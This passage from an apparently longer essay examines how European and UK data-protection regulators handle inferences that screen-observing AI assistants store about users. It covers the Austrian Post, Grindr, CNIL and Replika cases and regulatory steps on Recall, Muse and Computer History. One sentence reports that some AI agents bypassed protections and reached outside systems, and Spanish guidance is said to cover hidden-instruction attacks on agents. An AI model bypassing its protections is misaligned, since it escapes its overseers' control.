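A less drastic system could rewrite each affected proposition from the remaining evidence. That would keep more of the user model, but a language model would have to do the rewriting, and it might well infer the same thing about Ruth from her calendar and Daniel's messages.

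Deletion is least disruptive when propositions add little to the evidence behind them. "Ruth is busy on Thursday at 6", written from one calendar entry, can be deleted with that entry without affecting anything else. The revision stage makes deletion harder because it merges what the assistant saw on many evenings into general statements about Ruth's character and state of mind, the statements she is most likely to want removed.

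## Whether enforcement reaches what is inferred

Most ways of limiting an assistant's inferences make the product less useful or more expensive, so companies' willingness to adopt them depends partly on whether regulators penalise companies that don't. European authorities have penalised companies for using information about people's political opinions and sexual orientation without their permission, and an employer over screenshots. No regulator appears to have issued a formal decision on a consumer assistant that observes the screen.

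### Party affinities in Austria

Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, also sells address data for marketing. From 2017 it estimated how receptive people would be to advertising from each political party by applying survey results and election statistics to them based on facts such as their age and address. When journalists revealed the practice in January 2019, the company reportedly held such estimates for about 2.2 million people.

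In October 2019 the Austrian data-protection authority fined Austrian Post €18 million over its estimates of people's party affinities and its use of data on how often they received parcels and moved house. The Post argued that a party affinity was a statistical estimate about a type of person rather than information about an individual. The maker of Ruth's assistant might say the same about a proposition with a confidence of 0.3. The Austrian courts rejected the Post's argument. Once the company had stored an estimate under somebody's name, the estimate was data about that person's political opinions, and no Article 9 exception applied.

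The Federal Administrative Court annulled the fine on first appeal in November 2020 because the authority hadn't identified an individual whose conduct it attributed to the company. Three years later the CJEU held in *Deutsche Wohnen*, a German case, that regulators may fine a company without identifying such an individual. The annulment therefore rested on a procedural requirement that the CJEU has since rejected, and it did not finally settle whether the Post should pay.

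One man sued Austrian Post and asked for €1,000 because he was offended that its algorithm had given him a high affinity with a political party. The Austrian courts ordered the company to stop processing the data but refused him the money. In May 2023 the CJEU ruled that people can get compensation only if they show that a breach of the GDPR caused them damage, but the damage doesn't have to reach any particular level of seriousness.

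The Post had not shared this man's affinity with anyone. On the same reasoning, Ruth could sue over the inference "Ruth is depressed after the breakdown of her relationship" even if only the company had ever held it, provided she could prove it distressed her. Claims of this size would worry a large company only if many people sued together.

### Grindr's advertising partners

Grindr is a dating app mainly for gay, bisexual and transgender people. Its free version sent advertising companies users' location, age, gender and advertising identifier, and the fact that they used Grindr. In January 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council complained to Datatilsynet, the data-protection authority in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU. Datatilsynet fined Grindr 65 million kroner (about €6.5 million) in December 2021, after first proposing 100 million.

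Grindr had not told advertisers that any particular user was gay, and it pointed out that anyone may join. Datatilsynet replied that using the app strongly indicates that a person belongs to a sexual minority. This brought the information under Article 9, even though the indication is wrong for some users. Datatilsynet also found that users had not validly consented, because they had to accept the whole privacy policy to use the free app. Creating a profile that other users could see did not make their orientation public either.

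Norway's Privacy Appeals Board upheld the fine against Grindr in September 2023, as did the Oslo District Court in July 2024. The Grindr case is therefore the stronger precedent for a fine over a revealed attribute, but the Austrian case is closer when the attribute was calculated.

A company's lawyers would stress how both cases differ from a user model. The Post chose to calculate people's politics and sold the results. Grindr sent its data to outside companies, and the attribute was obvious from the app's name. The maker of a general-purpose assistant has not set out to infer anyone's politics and may show the conclusion only to the user. Under *Meta Platforms*, those differences don't take the sentence outside Article 9, but they might well affect whether a regulator takes up the case and how large a fine it imposes.

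### Screenshots of employees' computers

In the nearest case involving screens, the French authority, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 on 19 December 2024 for excessive surveillance of its employees, after complaints received in 2022 (Lewis Silkin, 2025). The company had run monitoring software on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022 (Arthur Cox, 2025).

The software was called Time Doctor, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *France*. PILA's *French supervisory body fines real estate company for excessive employee monitoring* (2025) lists periods of inactivity, the websites and programs people used, and regular screenshots among the data it collected. It recorded people as inactive if they didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time of between 3 and 15 minutes. The company had also classified certain websites as productive or unproductive, as the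 law firm Hogan Lovells explains, and the software counted the time spent on them.

Lawyers disagree about which rules the monitoring software broke. Arthur Cox says that it had no legal basis under Article 6, and that the breach of data minimisation concerned the company's cameras, which continuously recorded video and sound of staff. Hogan Lovells says that the software also broke the minimisation principle. The case's entry in Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists both provisions, along with the duties to inform people, secure their data and assess risks beforehand. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because an employer relying on legitimate interests must show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate, so excessive collection can also leave it without a legal basis.

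The entry lists neither purpose limitation nor Article 9. The CNIL objected that screenshots could capture private emails, conversations and passwords, but it didn't need to decide what anyone could infer from them. It examined only one inference, that an employee who isn't typing isn't working, and rejected it because the employee might be in a meeting or on the phone.

Several things made this case easier than one about Ruth's assistant would be:

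- The employer had decided to monitor its staff, so it was plainly the controller, and the household exemption could not apply.
- It had a narrow purpose, measuring working time and productivity. The CNIL could therefore ask whether screenshots were necessary for it, which is much harder to ask of "helping the user".
- Employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, so their consent would not have helped the company. Ruth switched her assistant on because she wanted it.
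- The employees knew enough about the monitoring to complain, and they had a reason to. People who like an assistant are less likely to report it.

The case would be a close precedent if an employer installed a screen-observing assistant on staff laptops and read the results. A €40,000 fine would barely deter a large technology company, but the amount reflects the defendant, an employer so small that the CNIL did not publish its name. A year earlier, the CNIL had fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million for a system that monitored workers' activity and performance.

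### Questions about Recall

Regulators have handled assistants mostly by asking questions. After Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, the ICO asked how Recall protected users' privacy, and the Irish Data Protection Commission, Microsoft's main privacy regulator in the EU, also requested information. Recall was then due to be on by default, and Meyer noted that European regulators generally don't accept that as evidence of consent.

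Microsoft announced the following month that Recall would be off by default, which fixed the most obvious legal problem. Regulators may not have caused the change, because security researchers had meanwhile shown that other programs could easily read Recall's database, and the bad publicity gave Microsoft reason enough to act. Neither authority appears to have published a finding on whether the original or the redesigned version complied with the law.

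The ICO has since said, in *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (January 2026), that its engagement led to changes in generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. These changes improved transparency and security, or stopped processing until the companies could meet their legal obligations. The page doesn't name Recall or describe what any one company changed, so outsiders can't tell whether Recall was among those products.

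### Ten AI developers

In 2025 the ICO began supervising 11 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that assistants run on. It chose them by market share, risk of breaking the rules and use of higher-risk training data. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten of them had made or promised changes. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) lists the ten as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into xAI's chatbot Grok.

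The list includes the makers of Recall, Computer History and Muse, but the published commitments mostly concern model training. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) describes clearer information, better ways for people to use their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO's stated demands were about personal data used to train models, so a company could meet all of them and still let a finished assistant record that its user is depressed.

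The ICO didn't claim to have solved the problem, even on training. Stan reports that the ICO thinks current practices still make compliance hard and has raised this with the government. The ICO says it will check whether the companies keep their promises. Its investigation of Grok suggests that it will use formal powers in some circumstances, although that case concerns harmful sexualised images and videos, not stored conclusions about users.

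The ICO also named the increasing personalisation of consumer AI services as a priority. This comes closer to addressing user models than anything in the commitments, but so far the ICO has only said that it intends to examine the issue.

### The call for evidence on agents

On the same day, the ICO published a call for evidence on agentic AI. It had already asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments, after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

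The document covers six themes, one of which combines fairness with purpose limitation. For each theme, it describes the problem, sets out what the ICO expects and asks for evidence (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO's January report had raised concerns about broad purposes and, in a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, about agents "rapidly inferring and creating new personal information at scale".

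Nothing in the call is binding. The responses, which were due by 20 November, will inform guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Rijo notes that the ICO will take the code into account when it enforces the law. A company that ignored the code would therefore be in a weaker position than one that ignores the January report. The guidance is due in spring 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026). By then, Computer History will have been available in Britain for more than half a year.

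### Muse

Meta launched Muse in the UK four days after the call closed. In a statement that day, the ICO said it had told Meta before the launch what data-protection law required, including that both users and "the wider public" be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. That wording helps people such as Daniel, whose information reaches an assistant through somebody else. But the ICO didn't explain in the statement how someone who has never used Muse would find out what it holds about them.

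Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, through which the ICO will examine the technology, how people experience it and what feedback it receives. This lets the regulator see the product while Meta is still developing it, which few complaints could do. But the statement doesn't set out what Meta must report, how often, or what happens if it stops, and it doesn't mention inferences or memory.

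The ICO has not said that Muse breaks any rule, and it keeps its formal powers whatever Meta does under the scheme. In a launch-day blog post, summarised by KBY Technologies, the ICO said it will act against organisations that rush products to market without meaningful controls for users.

The ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, also jointly advise users to learn how to edit or delete the information an agent stores, and to think carefully before giving it access to details about friends, family and colleagues. This advice is sensible, but it leaves Daniel relying on Ruth's caution, as he would with an assistant that runs only on her laptop.

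In talks before the launch, the CMA got Meta to revise Muse's terms of use, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The CMA did not give details of the clauses. Two regulators therefore influenced Muse within weeks, but the public knows little about what either achieved.

### Spanish and French papers on agents

Spain's AEPD published its guidance on AI agents on 18 February 2026. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, calls the AEPD the first European data-protection authority to issue such detailed guidance on them. The guidance covers weak control over what an agent can access, inadequate human oversight, and attacks that use hidden instructions to take control of an agent. Its advice on memory would limit a user model considerably if companies followed it. But guidance creates no new duties, and a company may argue in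 court that the authority has misread the law.

The CNIL's paper is more tentative. It is an "exploratory note" written with France's AI and Digital Council and published on 20 July 2026. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the note says that persistent memory gives agents a deep and changing knowledge of their users. An agent may also spread the data among many other agents, which makes it harder for people to see, correct or erase the data. It can also be hard to identify who is responsible.

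The note's most useful recommendation for user models is to separate memory by agent and by processing operation. The part of Ruth's assistant that drafts work emails could then not retrieve a conclusion drawn from Daniel's messages. The CNIL also recommends human oversight of critical actions and a way to shut the system down. It treats the GDPR as fully applicable to agents but thinks regulators will have to adapt their existing tools. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the view that existing law already covers everything, because a rule can apply to a product long before anyone knows how to enforce it.

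### What each step obliges a company to do

| Step | Legal force | Bearing on inferred attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Austrian decisions on party affinities, from 2019 | Binding on the Post; a court annulled the original fine on procedural grounds | Direct: the company calculated people's politics |
| Norwegian fine on Grindr, 2021 | Binding; an appeals board and a district court upheld it | Direct: use of the app indicated sexual orientation |
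| CNIL fine over staff screenshots, 2024 | Binding on the employer | Slight: the software treated a lack of typing as a lack of work |
| Enquiries about Recall, 2024 | Requests for information, with no published finding | Unknown |
| Spanish guidance and French note, 2026 | Neither creates new duties | Both address what agents remember about people |
| ICO call for evidence on agents, 2026 | None yet; it will inform a statutory code | Indirect, through purpose limitation |
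| Commitments by ten AI developers, 2026 | Voluntary, though the ICO is monitoring them | None reported |
| Muse monitoring scheme, 2026 | Voluntary | Unknown |

The binding decisions concern older kinds of product, and the steps taken on assistants are not binding. A lack of power to act against AI companies does not explain this. Italy's data-protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, and fined it €5 million in 2025. The authority objected to the company's legal basis, its privacy notice and its failure to keep children out. A regulator can establish these faults without examining what the chatbot has inferred about anyone.

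### Quiet success or no test yet

An optimist could argue that the law changes products before launch, so few penalties follow. Recall was originally going to record people by default, but they must now switch it on. OpenAI kept Chronicle, which took screenshots, out of the EU and the UK, and released Computer History there without screenshots. Meta had to discuss Muse with the ICO before British users could install it. If regulators persuade companies to fix products before launch, users are better off than they would be with a large fine five years later.

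This is plausible, but each example has another possible explanation. Microsoft may have acted because security researchers had embarrassed it, and OpenAI may have kept Chronicle back for reasons unrelated to data protection. In addition, the changes that outsiders can see concern defaults, capture and notices, which regulators can check from a product's settings and documents. To find out whether an assistant records statements about its users' health, regulators would have to inspect the memories it has stored about many users, with permission, or run it on test accounts that contain relevant clues.

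The evidence better fits the other reading, that nobody has yet tested the law on a general user model. No binding decision concerns an open-ended set of conclusions that a product keeps for its user's own benefit, or tests whether "helping the user" is a specific purpose. Given the CJEU's judgments, a regulator would probably win the argument that a sentence such as "Ruth has depression" is health data. The judgments give much less guidance on whether her consent was specific enough, or what the company owes Daniel.

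Computer History has been available in the EU and the UK for less than four months, so the lack of a decision does not show that regulators have chosen to leave such products alone. Datatilsynet took almost two years to fine Grindr after the complaint, and the French employees waited about as long or longer. At that pace, someone who had complained about Computer History on the day it reached Europe could expect a first decision in the second half of 2028, before any appeal.

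Even when private commitments work, they give other companies no reasoning to follow and Ruth nothing to cite in court. If Meta agreed to stop Muse from storing guesses about people's health, OpenAI would not have to do the same.

A first case might be easiest to bring over Computer History. It stores its memories as plain text on the user's own Mac, so a user who found a sentence about her health there could attach the file to her complaint. The regulator would still have to ask OpenAI how often the software writes such sentences, and for what purpose. In the EU, the Irish authority would probably lead the case because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. A British user would complain to the ICO, whose guidance on inferences would support her.
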